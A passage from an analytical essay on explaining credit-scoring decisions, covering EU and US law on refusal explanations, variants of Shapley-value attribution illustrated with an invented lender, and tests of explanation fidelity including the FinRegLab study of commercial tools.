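*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, interprets the GDPR provision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, so it did not appear to describe the calculation behind the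 refusal.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

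The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but it held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is easy enough to understand. The company had to explain the calculation however complex it was. If the refusal was based on a different result from the one CK had received, the company had to explain how it had reached the result it had actually used.

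The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is an input claim, whereas the "procedure and principles actually applied" seems to be a process claim. A lender could give applicants the same list of changes whether it ran the direct or the two-step program. But the Court also requires the explanation to let a person understand which of her data the decision used. Only the two-step program uses income in its calculation, so a complete list of the data used would differ between the two programs. The judgment leaves national courts to decide how much of the procedure a lender must describe beyond the list of changes.

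Bauer and colleagues interpret the Court as meaning an explanation that would show a person what she could change to get a different prediction. This goes beyond the judgment. The Court referred to variations in the data, and the main purpose it gave for the right was to let people comment on a decision and contest it. An input claim is often enough for that purpose, but it can mislead someone who plans to reapply. The lender could truthfully tell the invented applicant that a different income entry would have made no difference. She might conclude that earning more would not help, even though an average income would get her the loan.

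The judgment also affects who can check an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out laws like Austria's, which as a general rule denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. It held that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority could therefore compare an explanation with the calculation even if the applicant never sees the formula. Bauer and colleagues suggest going further by creating a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies, which would report on how the scores work.

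The AI Act's provision concerns the wider procedure as well as the model. Explaining an AI system's role would presumably include whether a loan officer could overrule the score and whether she did. This is a process claim about the lender, which testing the model alone could not verify. Bauer and colleagues point out that the Act does not explain how this duty differs from the one in the GDPR.

On the most natural reading of the amended Act, a refused borrower cannot use Article 86 until December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's first amendment to the Act, came into force in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses whose date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself is not among the 11 changes listed on the independent site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so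 it appears to have applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the amended *Article 113* delays the sections that classify systems as high-risk.

The consumer credit directive, which will matter sooner, gives the borrower a right to human intervention. She can get a clear explanation from the lender of how it assessed her creditworthiness, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive's preamble adds that the explanation should include the main variables. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The lender must explain the risks of the automated processing, but it does not have to show that any variable causes default.

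### Complying without an outcome claim

The invented lender could satisfy all these rules with true statements and never find out whether utilisation affects risk. Its US notice would accurately give "utilisation", the only factor the model scores, as the reason. In the EU, it could describe the calculation and add that a utilisation entry of 1.0 or less would have led to approval, since the score would then have been no higher than 50. Its validators would find no error in the scores.

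The law does not require lenders to show that the factors they cite cause default, and for good reason. The CFPB described the notice as a way to discourage discrimination and to let people correct mistakes in their files, and both depend on knowing what the lender actually used. If lenders could cite only proven causes of default, an applicant refused because of the age of her car might never learn why. Lenders might also cite reasons that sound sensible, such as low income, instead of the ones their models use.

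Another of the CFPB's purposes was to help people improve their credit status, but the rules do less for this than they seem to. Such advice depends on a score claim, which a US lender does not have to work out. The lender does not even have to state whether a factor was too high or too low. A notice that lists only "length of residence" makes such a limited prediction that it would be hard to disprove. A validator could show that the model did not score the factor, or that other factors mattered more, but would need the lender's internal figures for either.

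A bank needs an outcome claim when it uses the same reason for another purpose. If the lender encouraged its customers to pay down their cards, expecting fewer of them to default, it would be relying on an effect that neither the notice nor the validation had tested. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and recommends considering further analysis before extending a model to a new use. The guidance is not enforceable, so the bank would largely decide for itself whether to run that analysis.

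## Dividing a score among its inputs

A traditional scorecard gives each factor its own points, but a model whose inputs interact does not. Suppose a model adds 10 risk points for a missed payment, 20 for a nearly full credit card, and another 30 if an applicant has both. An applicant with both gets 60 points. Adding the missed payment to a clean record raises the score by 10, but adding it to the record of someone with a nearly full card raises it by 40. Both statements are correct input claims, and the lender has to choose one number to report.

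### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value is an average of such numbers. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game, and it has become one of the most popular ways to explain a single model output. To compute it, an analyst introduces the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. The missed payment adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the full card, so its value is 25. The full card adds 20 or 50, so its value is 35. The values add up to 60, but neither is the effect of a particular change. If the credit bureau deleted the missed payment from the applicant's file, her score would fall by 40 points, not 25.

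For a model with n features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected score when the analyst uses the applicant's own values for the features in S and treats the others as unknown. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

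No other formula has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal values. If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. But these properties concern v, not the model, so an analyst cannot use them to choose v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes that choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

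The invented applicant has an income of −1 and a utilisation of 1.5, and the lender's model multiplies utilisation by 50. With both features unknown, the expected score is the population average of 0. With both known, it is 75. Each of the two possible orders gets half the weight:

- income: ½ [v(income) − 0] + ½ [75 − v(utilisation)]
- utilisation: ½ [v(utilisation) − 0] + ½ [75 − v(income)]

The model uses only utilisation, so knowing that feature determines the score, and v(utilisation) is 75 in every version below. The versions differ on v(income), the expected score when the analyst knows the applicant's income but not how much of her card credit she uses.

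### Four ways to treat an unknown feature

The marginal version keeps the income entry at −1 and draws utilisation at random from the whole population, regardless of income. The population's average utilisation is 0, so v(income) = 50 × 0 = 0. Income gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(75 − 75) = 0, and utilisation gets ½(75 − 0) + ½(75 − 0) = 75.

The conditional version fills in utilisation only from people who share the applicant's income. Their average utilisation is −0.6 × (−1) = 0.6, so v(income) = 50 × 0.6 = 30. Income gets ½(30 − 0) + ½(75 − 75) = 15, and utilisation gets ½(75 − 0) + ½(75 − 30) = 60.

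Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional version can credit an input the model ignores. In their example, a model returns the first of two inputs, each coded 0 or 1, and the two inputs always match in the data. If both values are equally common, a person with two 1s gets an output ½ above the average. The conditional version credits each input with ¼, although changing the second input would not change the output. The marginal version credits the first input with the whole ½.

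*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) criticises the marginal version for splicing data points together and running the model on highly unrealistic inputs, which would be justified only if all the features were independent. On a credit file, it could combine one person's card balance with another's credit limit and a third person's utilisation, even though utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The model will still score this record, but the lender has no real borrowers to check the score against. The marginal numbers still correctly describe what the model does with edited entries, but if they depend heavily on impossible records, a validator can learn little from them about how the model treats real applicants.

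Grouping related fields removes part of this problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats balance, limit and utilisation as one block and replaces all three together. Grouping makes the reason less specific, because a large value for the block does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. Adding up separate values for the three fields also does not generally give the block's value.

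In the causal version, v(income) is the expected score if an intervention set the applicant's income to −1 and her utilisation responded. Under the invented equations, utilisation would then average 0.6, so v(income) is 30 and the result is again 15 for income and 60 for utilisation. This matches the conditional result because income's effect on utilisation is the only link between the two features.

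Suppose instead that income and card utilisation move together only because of a common cause, such as region. The lender's records could look the same, so the conditional version would still give 15 and 60. But setting a person's income would not change her utilisation, so the causal v(income) would be 0 and the causal version would give 0 and 75.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed this version because the marginal one misses indirect effects. The paper used a model trained to predict bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. The marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in much the same way. The causal values also gave credit to the season, which affects temperature, and so distinguished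 a cool October day from a warm December one.

Heskes and colleagues support their choice of causal values partly with theories of how people assign causes. These theories support the plausibility of causal values, but user studies are left to later work. The stronger argument in lending is that some changes to an applicant's circumstances alter her other features, and marginal values don't account for these effects.

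In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Feige and Rowat restrict the orders instead. They keep the conditional expectation but allow only orders in which a known cause comes before its effects. With income first, the only permitted order gives income 30 − 0 = 30 and utilisation 75 − 30 = 45. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this method is appealing because an analyst can use even incomplete causal knowledge. If she knows only that one feature comes before the others, she can put it first and average over all orders of the rest.

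Asymmetric Shapley values are sensitive to the assumed order of the inputs. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when two independent yes-or-no inputs differ and 0 when they agree. When the output is 1, each input has a value of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

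| Version | v(income) | Value for income | Value for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Conditional | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Causal, income affects utilisation | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Causal, common cause only | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Asymmetric, income first | 30 | 30 | 45 |

As worked out earlier, the applicant's score would fall by 30 points if her income rose to the average. The asymmetric value for income is also 30. The causal value is only 15, because it averages in the order where utilisation comes first. In that order, utilisation is already fixed at 1.5, so income has no effect on the score. The applicant needs to lose 25 points to be approved, so if the lender attributed 15 points to her income, she might wrongly conclude that an average income would not be enough.

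The asymmetric value for utilisation has a different weakness. It is 45 points, but changing her utilisation entry to the average would lower her score by 75. The 45 points (50 × 0.9) reflect only the part of her utilisation that comes from her medical bill, not the part that comes from her low income.

### What "interventional" means in software

SHAP, a widely used method and software package for explaining models, is based on Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined v with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that v should be defined with the marginal expectation, and they note that the package's method for tree models has since changed to match. SHAP's documentation of results for tree models needs careful reading because, as Heskes and colleagues explain, "interventional"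 values causally explain the prediction algorithm but ignore causal relationships between features in the real world.

The label "interventional" is accurate, since the calculation does set some of the program's entries from outside. But an interventional value of zero for income is an input claim, and a loan officer could easily mistake it for a score claim.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) separates the two readings with a medical example. The question "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" concerns the inputs that directly affect the model, while "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" also covers indirect effects. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and the model uses only whether they smoke. The marginal version gives the gene no credit for the prediction, but the causal version gives it some.

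Marginal values therefore support input claims, but only as averages over orders and over the people used to fill in the unknown entries. Causal and asymmetric values are relevant to score claims if the assumed graph is right. Even then, calculating the effect of a particular change directly from the assumed equations is safer, as the applicant's income example shows.

Conditional values alone do not support any of the four causal claims. They show how much information a feature gives about the score, so an analyst can use them to check whether the score carries information about something that is not an input to the model.

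Sudjianto and Burakov study a related quantity, how much information a feature adds about default once the lender knows everything else in the file. In their illustration, the other features imply a default probability of 10%, and adding the information about card debt raises it to 20%. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. They point out that this number does not measure the effect of intervening on the card balance. In the invented population, income adds no information about risk once the lender knows utilisation, even though income affects risk and utilisation does not.

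An outcome claim needs a different v. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant, the do-Shapley value, that replaces the model's score with the real outcome. In the invented population, setting income to −1 gives an average risk of 30, while setting utilisation to 1.5 leaves it at 0. Setting both also gives 30. Income therefore gets ½(30 − 0) + ½(30 − 0) = 30, and utilisation gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(30 − 30) = 0. The total is 30 instead of 75 because the applicant's medical bill, which accounts for the other 45 points of her risk, is not a feature. This calculation requires knowing the true risk equation.

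None of these versions can support a process claim, because each would give the same values for the direct and two-step programs.

### The comparison group

A Shapley value also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a decision when the model uses several features, but not when it uses only one, as the invented lender's model does.

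Suppose another lender uses a scorecard on which higher totals are better and the pass mark is 80. An applicant earns 10 points for length of residence, 20 for utilisation and 15 for recent credit inquiries, for a total of 45. Regulation B's official comments allow the lender to compare her either with all applicants or with those who just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
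|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| Utilisation | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 25 | 10 | 24 | 9 |

Her main shortfall is in utilisation when she is compared with all applicants, but in residence when she is compared with those who just passed. The scorecard has no interactions, so the order in which features are introduced does not affect the shortfalls, and the difference comes entirely from the comparison group. Both reasons are true, but if the notice does not name the group, the applicant cannot tell which comparison the reason is based on.

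Lenders can also compare a refused application with a single reference point that the model would approve. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo. They say lenders commonly choose a point with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest point that would be approved, which would show the applicant the smallest change she needs. But the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and each applicant would have a different reference point, which may be hard to explain to customers.

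Even "those who just passed" can mean more than one group. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared individual refused applicants with groups of 50 who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available card credit. When they chose the 50 at random, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they chose the 50 whom the model's trees treated most like her, card debt contributed most. This second group had delinquency histories closer to hers and used an average of 27% of their available card credit. A lender could pick whichever group produced the reason it preferred, so a validator should ask for the selection rule before seeing the results.

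Having repayment records only for the people a lender accepted can also distort the comparison. In the same simulation, an earlier lending policy accepted 69% of applicants, whose default rate was 3.3%, compared with 8.7% among all applicants. If such a policy screened out people with high utilisation, existing borrowers would have lower average utilisation than applicants. A new applicant's utilisation would then look more unusual compared with existing borrowers than with all applicants.

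### Attribution along the arrows of a causal graph

Causal and asymmetric values differ because utilisation has two sources, the applicant's income and her medical bill, but each method gives it a single number. Some newer methods instead attribute the score to the edges, or arrows, of a causal graph. Sun and colleagues call theirs DAG-SHAP, after directed acyclic graphs, whose arrows never form a loop.

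For the invented applicant, the graph has three arrows: from income to utilisation, from income to the score, and from utilisation to the score. An analyst introduces them one at a time, and each new arrow begins to transmit the applicant's own value instead of a random person's. The arrow from income to utilisation must come before the one from utilisation to the score, which leaves three possible orders. In all three:

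- the arrow from income to utilisation adds 30 points, because average utilisation rises from 0 to 0.6;
- the arrow from income to the score adds nothing, because the model ignores the income entry;
- the arrow from utilisation to the score adds the remaining 45 points.

Each feature's value is the sum of its outgoing arrows, so income gets 30 and utilisation gets 45. These are the same totals as in the asymmetric version, but the arrows also show that all of income's contribution passes through utilisation.

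The totals can differ when features interact. Suppose the model's score were 50 x2 − 10 x1 x2, so that utilisation raised the score more when income was low. The applicant would score 75 + 15 = 90, and the population average would be 6, leaving 84 points to divide. With income first, the asymmetric version gives income 30 points and utilisation 54. DAG-SHAP gives them 33 and 51, because it also allows the direct arrow from income to the score to come after the one from utilisation. The direct arrow adds 15 points there, but only 6 if it comes between the other two. Sun and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a cause can receive credit for interacting with its effects.

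Raising the applicant's income to the average would lower her utilisation to 0.9 and her score by 45 points, to 45. Neither result gives this effect. Sun and colleagues state that they are dividing up one prediction, not estimating causal effects. An applicant who asks how a higher income would change her score still needs the separate calculation.

Earlier graph-based methods differ in what they credit. Shapley Flow, for example, credits whole routes from a source to the output. Sun and colleagues argue that it gives only features without incoming arrows a contribution of their own. If they are right, Shapley Flow could not properly credit utilisation with the 45 points that come from the medical bill.

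In experiments by Sun and colleagues, DAG-SHAP came closest to a benchmark on artificial data, census data and US wage data. For a neural network trained on the artificial data, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, the next best method. Sun and colleagues constructed the benchmark by splitting features into copies, one for each arrow, and computing asymmetric causal values on the new graph, where that method satisfies the properties they consider desirable. The experiments therefore show only that DAG-SHAP approximates an answer defined by those properties. None of the experiments used credit data, and a lender would also have to find out whether its own graph was correct.

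### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid some of these choices by using a model that people can read directly. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, recommend training a complex model, using SHAP to find its most important features, and then training a simpler model on those features alone. They report that models with 10 features performed about as well as the complex one on loans from the online lender LendingClub. Since SHAP only helps select the features, errors in its attributions may lead to a worse choice of features but do not make the final model's explanation false.

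One of the simple models they use is an explainable boosting machine, which has the form

score = b + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn).

Each g is a curve for one feature. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, taking the features in turn and fitting each tree to the error that remains. A loan officer can plot the curve for utilisation and see how much any level of it adds to the score. The model can also include terms for pairs of features. Penalised logistic tree regression instead uses trees with one or two splits to create yes-or-no features, such as whether utilisation exceeds a threshold, and gives each one a weight in a logistic regression.

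Nair and colleagues show that when each feature has its own curve, feature k contributes gk at the applicant's value minus gk at the reference value, with no need to average over orders. If the model has a term for two features together, the lender can report it as a joint reason instead of dividing it. If the lender actually runs the published formula, a reader can also see how the formula combines the features. This is direct evidence for a process claim, which no Shapley value can provide.

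The main argument against such models is that they may predict less well. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in which more flexible methods improved predictions enough to reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. But they also cite tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as complex tree models, so a lender should compare both kinds of model on its own data before deciding that it needs the complex one.

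Even a readable model has to be explained against a chosen comparison group, as the scorecard example shows. Reading the model is also not enough to establish the score claim. The invented lender's formula, 50 times utilisation, is very easy to read, but nobody could tell from it that a higher income would lower the applicant's score.

The outcome claim is at least as hard to establish. In a logistic regression, raising a feature by one unit multiplies the predicted odds of default by a fixed factor when the other features stay the same. This is an input claim about the prediction, but readers can easily mistake it for the effect of a real change on default. Selecting a few strong predictors can also remove the causes of default from the model. In the invented population, a lender looking for a simple and accurate model would keep utilisation and drop income, even though income is the only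 recorded feature that affects risk.

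## Testing an attribution by changing the model's inputs

Once a lender has chosen a version of the Shapley value and a comparison group, it can compute attributions for every applicant, whether or not they describe its model well. To check them, an analyst can change an applicant's inputs, rerun the model and compare the new score with the one the attributions imply. This kind of test suits claims about how inputs affect the model's score.

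### Setting up the test

The analyst should first write down what the attribution predicts. The invented applicant's marginal values predict that replacing her utilisation entry with the average will lower her score by 75 points, and that replacing her income entry with the average will not change it. They don't predict the effect of a small cut in utilisation, because in another model with the same marginal values, most of the 75 points might come from crossing a single threshold. A refusal notice that lists four reasons without numbers predicts only that those four matter more than the rest. An analyst who skips this step can easily choose a test that the explanation happens to pass.

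The tester must also choose what replaces the original entries. Most scoring models need a value in every field, so removing a feature means replacing its value, perhaps with the average, another applicant's value or an approved applicant's value. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary, since the notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo paper on refusal reasons allows this but illustrates its method with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. A notice based on such a profile could tell an applicant that she fell short on a factor where she did as well as many people who got the loan.

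A fall in the score is weak evidence by itself, because refused applicants tend to be worse than average on many features, and replacing almost any four of those features with averages will lower the predicted risk. The analyst therefore needs a benchmark, and the easiest to beat is four features chosen at random. A harder benchmark is a simple ranking, such as the features on which the applicant is furthest from the average, or one fixed list used for every applicant. If the fixed list does as well as the attribution, the tool has added nothing specific to the applicant.

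Finally, the analyst repeats the test on many applicants and looks at the spread of the results as well as the average. A tool might work well for people with missed payments and badly for people with short credit histories. The analyst also reports results separately for applicants near the cut-off, because a small error there can change whether the model would have approved them.

### Removing, keeping and predicting

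Shanklin and colleagues set out three common measures of whether an explanation passes. Let s be the score in favour of the decision, such as the predicted probability of default when the lender has refused someone. Let x be the applicant's record and R the set of features that the explanation names. The first two measures are:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R replaced)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R replaced)

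Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the features named in an explanation are removed, and it should be high for a good explanation. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only those features are kept, so it should be low. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed both measures for models that classify text, where an analyst can remove features by deleting words.

The third measure, infidelity, comes from Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues and uses the attribution's numbers as well as its ranking:

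infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is a change to the record, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses, and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions φ predict for that change. If each feature is either kept or replaced, I is 1 for replaced features and 0 for the others, so the predicted fall is the sum of the replaced features' attributions. The measure averages the squared error in the predicted fall, so lower is better.

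These measures can give completely different results for a very simple model. Suppose a model refuses anyone with two late payments or a utilisation above 80%, and an applicant has both faults. The baseline has neither, and the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Whichever fault is introduced first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

An explanation might name only the late payments. If the analyst keeps them and replaces the utilisation, the model still refuses, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. If the analyst replaces the late payments and keeps the utilisation, the model still refuses, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value. An explanation that names both faults does well on both measures.

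A second model, which refuses only people who have both faults, gives this applicant the same Shapley values. Whichever fault is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each fault again averages ½.

| Result for the applicant with both faults | Either fault is enough for refusal | Refusal needs both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Comprehensiveness of naming late payments alone (high is good) | 0 | 1 |
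| Sufficiency of naming late payments alone (low is good) | 0 | 1 |
| Entries that must change for approval | Both | Either one |

An applicant who found that the bureau had wrongly recorded her late payments would want to know which model had assessed her. She could not learn this from the Shapley values, but she could learn it from two runs of the model.

Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries. According to the Shapley values, replacing one fault under the first model should lower the score by ½, but the score does not change. Replacing both should lower it by 1, and it does. If the three changes are equally likely, infidelity is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = 1/6. If the analyst replaces only one feature at a time, infidelity rises to ¼, while an attribution of zero to both faults has an infidelity of 0, the best possible, even though it implies that neither fault had anything to do with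 the refusal. The test should therefore include joint changes as well as single ones when either fault alone is enough for a refusal.

### The LendingClub experiment

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared marginal and conditional Shapley values, which they call interventional and observational, by changing a model's inputs. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans and computed both sets of values for each applicant. They ranked the applicant's features by each set, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default after each step. A better explanation should lower the log odds faster.

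The marginal ranking did much better. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that conditional values give credit to features the model hardly uses, and replacing those features barely changes the prediction. The results varied widely between applicants, partly because applicants who are already close to average gain little when their values are replaced with the average.

There is an obvious objection to this experiment. In a linear model, feature i has the marginal Shapley value

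φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is its weight, x_i the applicant's value and μ_i the average. Replacing x_i with μ_i lowers the log odds by exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i). The test therefore makes the very change that the marginal values assume. If the features run from the largest positive value downwards, the total fall after any number of steps is the largest that any ranking could achieve. Conditional values could at best have tied.

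Despite this objection, marginal values are the right ones for a claim about what happens when somebody edits the entries, and Chen and colleagues derive that result from the formula. The experiment also shows that the choice matters on real loan data, where features are correlated. But it is not independent evidence that marginal values are more faithful in general, because a different replacement would have favoured the other version.

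For example, the invented applicant has marginal values of 0 for income and 75 for utilisation, and conditional values of 15 and 60. Suppose the analyst replaces her income, her utilisation or both, with equal probability. In the first column below, the replacements come from the whole population. In the second, they come from people who match her on any input the analyst keeps. If the analyst replaces only utilisation, the new value comes from people with her income, whose average score is 30.

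| Infidelity of | Replacements from the whole population | Replacements from people who share her other entry |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal values (0, 75) | 0 | 300 |
| Conditional values (15, 60) | 150 | 150 |

The marginal values do better on the first test and worse on the second, although both tests use the same applicant and model. A lender therefore can't interpret a vendor's report that its tool ranked first unless the vendor also says which test it used.

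Chen and colleagues also say their measure shows what would help hypothetical applicants get a loan. That would be a score claim, but the experiment only edited entries in a file.

A more demanding test would use models with interactions and compare tools that lenders might really buy.

### Commercial tools on US credit files

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford's business school, released it in 2022 and updated it the following year. The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted a serious default on any credit card within two years. Two simple models (a logistic regression and a small neural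 network) used 44 features, and two complex ones (a model made of many decision trees and a larger neural network) used 652.

Five of the seven companies in the study supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Each tool named four features for each of 3,000 applicants whose default probability, according to the tree model, was above the study's 10% cut-off. Six of the nine tools used SHAP. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for records close to the applicant's.

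The researchers ran two tests of fidelity. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant as similar as possible on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If so, something other than those features must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they shifted the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured the change in predicted default. The table gives the average results for the complex models.

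| Source of the four features | Neighbours the model would accept | Change in predicted default | Refused applicants who then fell below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (four tools) | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The first group of tools clearly beat both random choice and a harder benchmark, in which the researchers changed the feature most closely correlated with each named one. LIME beat either benchmark only 56% of the time. Its average effect was in the wrong direction, which may be partly because the main version of the test made as many changes as possible, including some unfavourable ones, but a stricter version gave similar results.

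The two remaining SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, and one did badly: the model would have accepted 24% of the neighbours. This is probably because the ranking ignored the sign of each value. A feature with a large negative value lowered the applicant's predicted risk, but a ranking by absolute size can still list it as a reason for refusing her. Both kinds of tool use SHAP, so a lender cannot rely on a vendor's choice of method without checking how the vendor turns the values into reasons.

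Even with the best tool, only 15% of refused applicants moved below the 10% cut-off. The tool's reasons could still be correct, because many applicants started far above the cut-off and a model with hundreds of features gives each one little weight. Even the four largest contributors may account for only a small part of the score. The result shows that four reasons can convey little about a complex model. When companies explained models they had built themselves, the share of applicants who moved below the cut-off ranged from 11% to 38%.

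The neighbour test needs some care because it compares real people instead of changing inputs, and people who match on one feature tend to be similar on others. In the invented population, suppose that income and expense shocks follow bell curves. The lender would accept about 84% of all applicants but only 69% of those with the applicant's low income. Naming income would therefore score better on this test than choosing a neighbour at random, even though the model ignores income. Blattner and colleagues say that the test implicitly accounts for correlations, which helps if the lender wants to know which kinds of applicants it refuses. The perturbation test is better evidence for an input claim.

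The researchers compared the tools' answers with each other. For the complex models, pairs of tools in the best group shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. For the logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1. Much of the disagreement came from tools choosing different features with nearly the same meaning. A simple model might use one measure of mortgage delinquency where a complex one has separate entries for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 categories, such as utilisation or severe delinquency, the best group's agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.3. Sorting them into just four categories, by type of loan, raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories, tools will often agree by chance.

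Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than fidelity, since tools that share a method can make the same mistakes. A tool also need not give the same reasons for different models. The greatest overlap for one type of tool across two models was 30%, possibly because the models had learned different patterns.

Lenders can draw only limited conclusions from the study. The researchers did not know the true reasons for any prediction, so they could show that a tool beat a benchmark but not that it had found the four most important features. The credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies, so they could not test the wording that applicants would read. Their models were also much less refined than a lender's would be. However, a lender could easily repeat the tests on its own model, using applicants close to its own cut-off.

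### When the criteria disagree

For the logistic regression, the two fidelity tests ranked the tools in opposite orders, so a lender that ran only one test would have chosen a different tool depending on which test it ran. The best SHAP group did better on neighbours, with 9% accepted against 18% for LIME. LIME did better when the researchers changed the features, lowering predicted default by an average of 12 points against 7. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear approximation suits a model that is close to linear.

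The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports similar reversals across studies, with evaluations on the same benchmarks reaching incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. It also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

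Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. Their proof uses an artificial model with four yes-or-no inputs, whose score never falls when an input is switched on, so the disagreement does not depend on erratic model behaviour. The proof does not establish how often such disagreements occur on credit files.

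Another of their examples is closer to lending. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

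The formulas above show what is at stake in choosing a criterion here. The four factors together add 9.5 to her log odds.

| Two reasons named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 7 | 6.5 |

Comprehensiveness favours the notice that mentions utilisation, and sufficiency favours the one that doesn't.

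Shanklin and colleagues think the choice depends on what the notice is for. If it is meant to help people find errors, it makes sense to measure how far correcting each factor would lower the score. But they point out that a ranking by single corrections would leave out two faults if either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. As a minimum, it would be sensible for a validator to examine both single and joint corrections, and to have the lender name its main criterion before it sees the results.

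### Correlated features and impossible applicants

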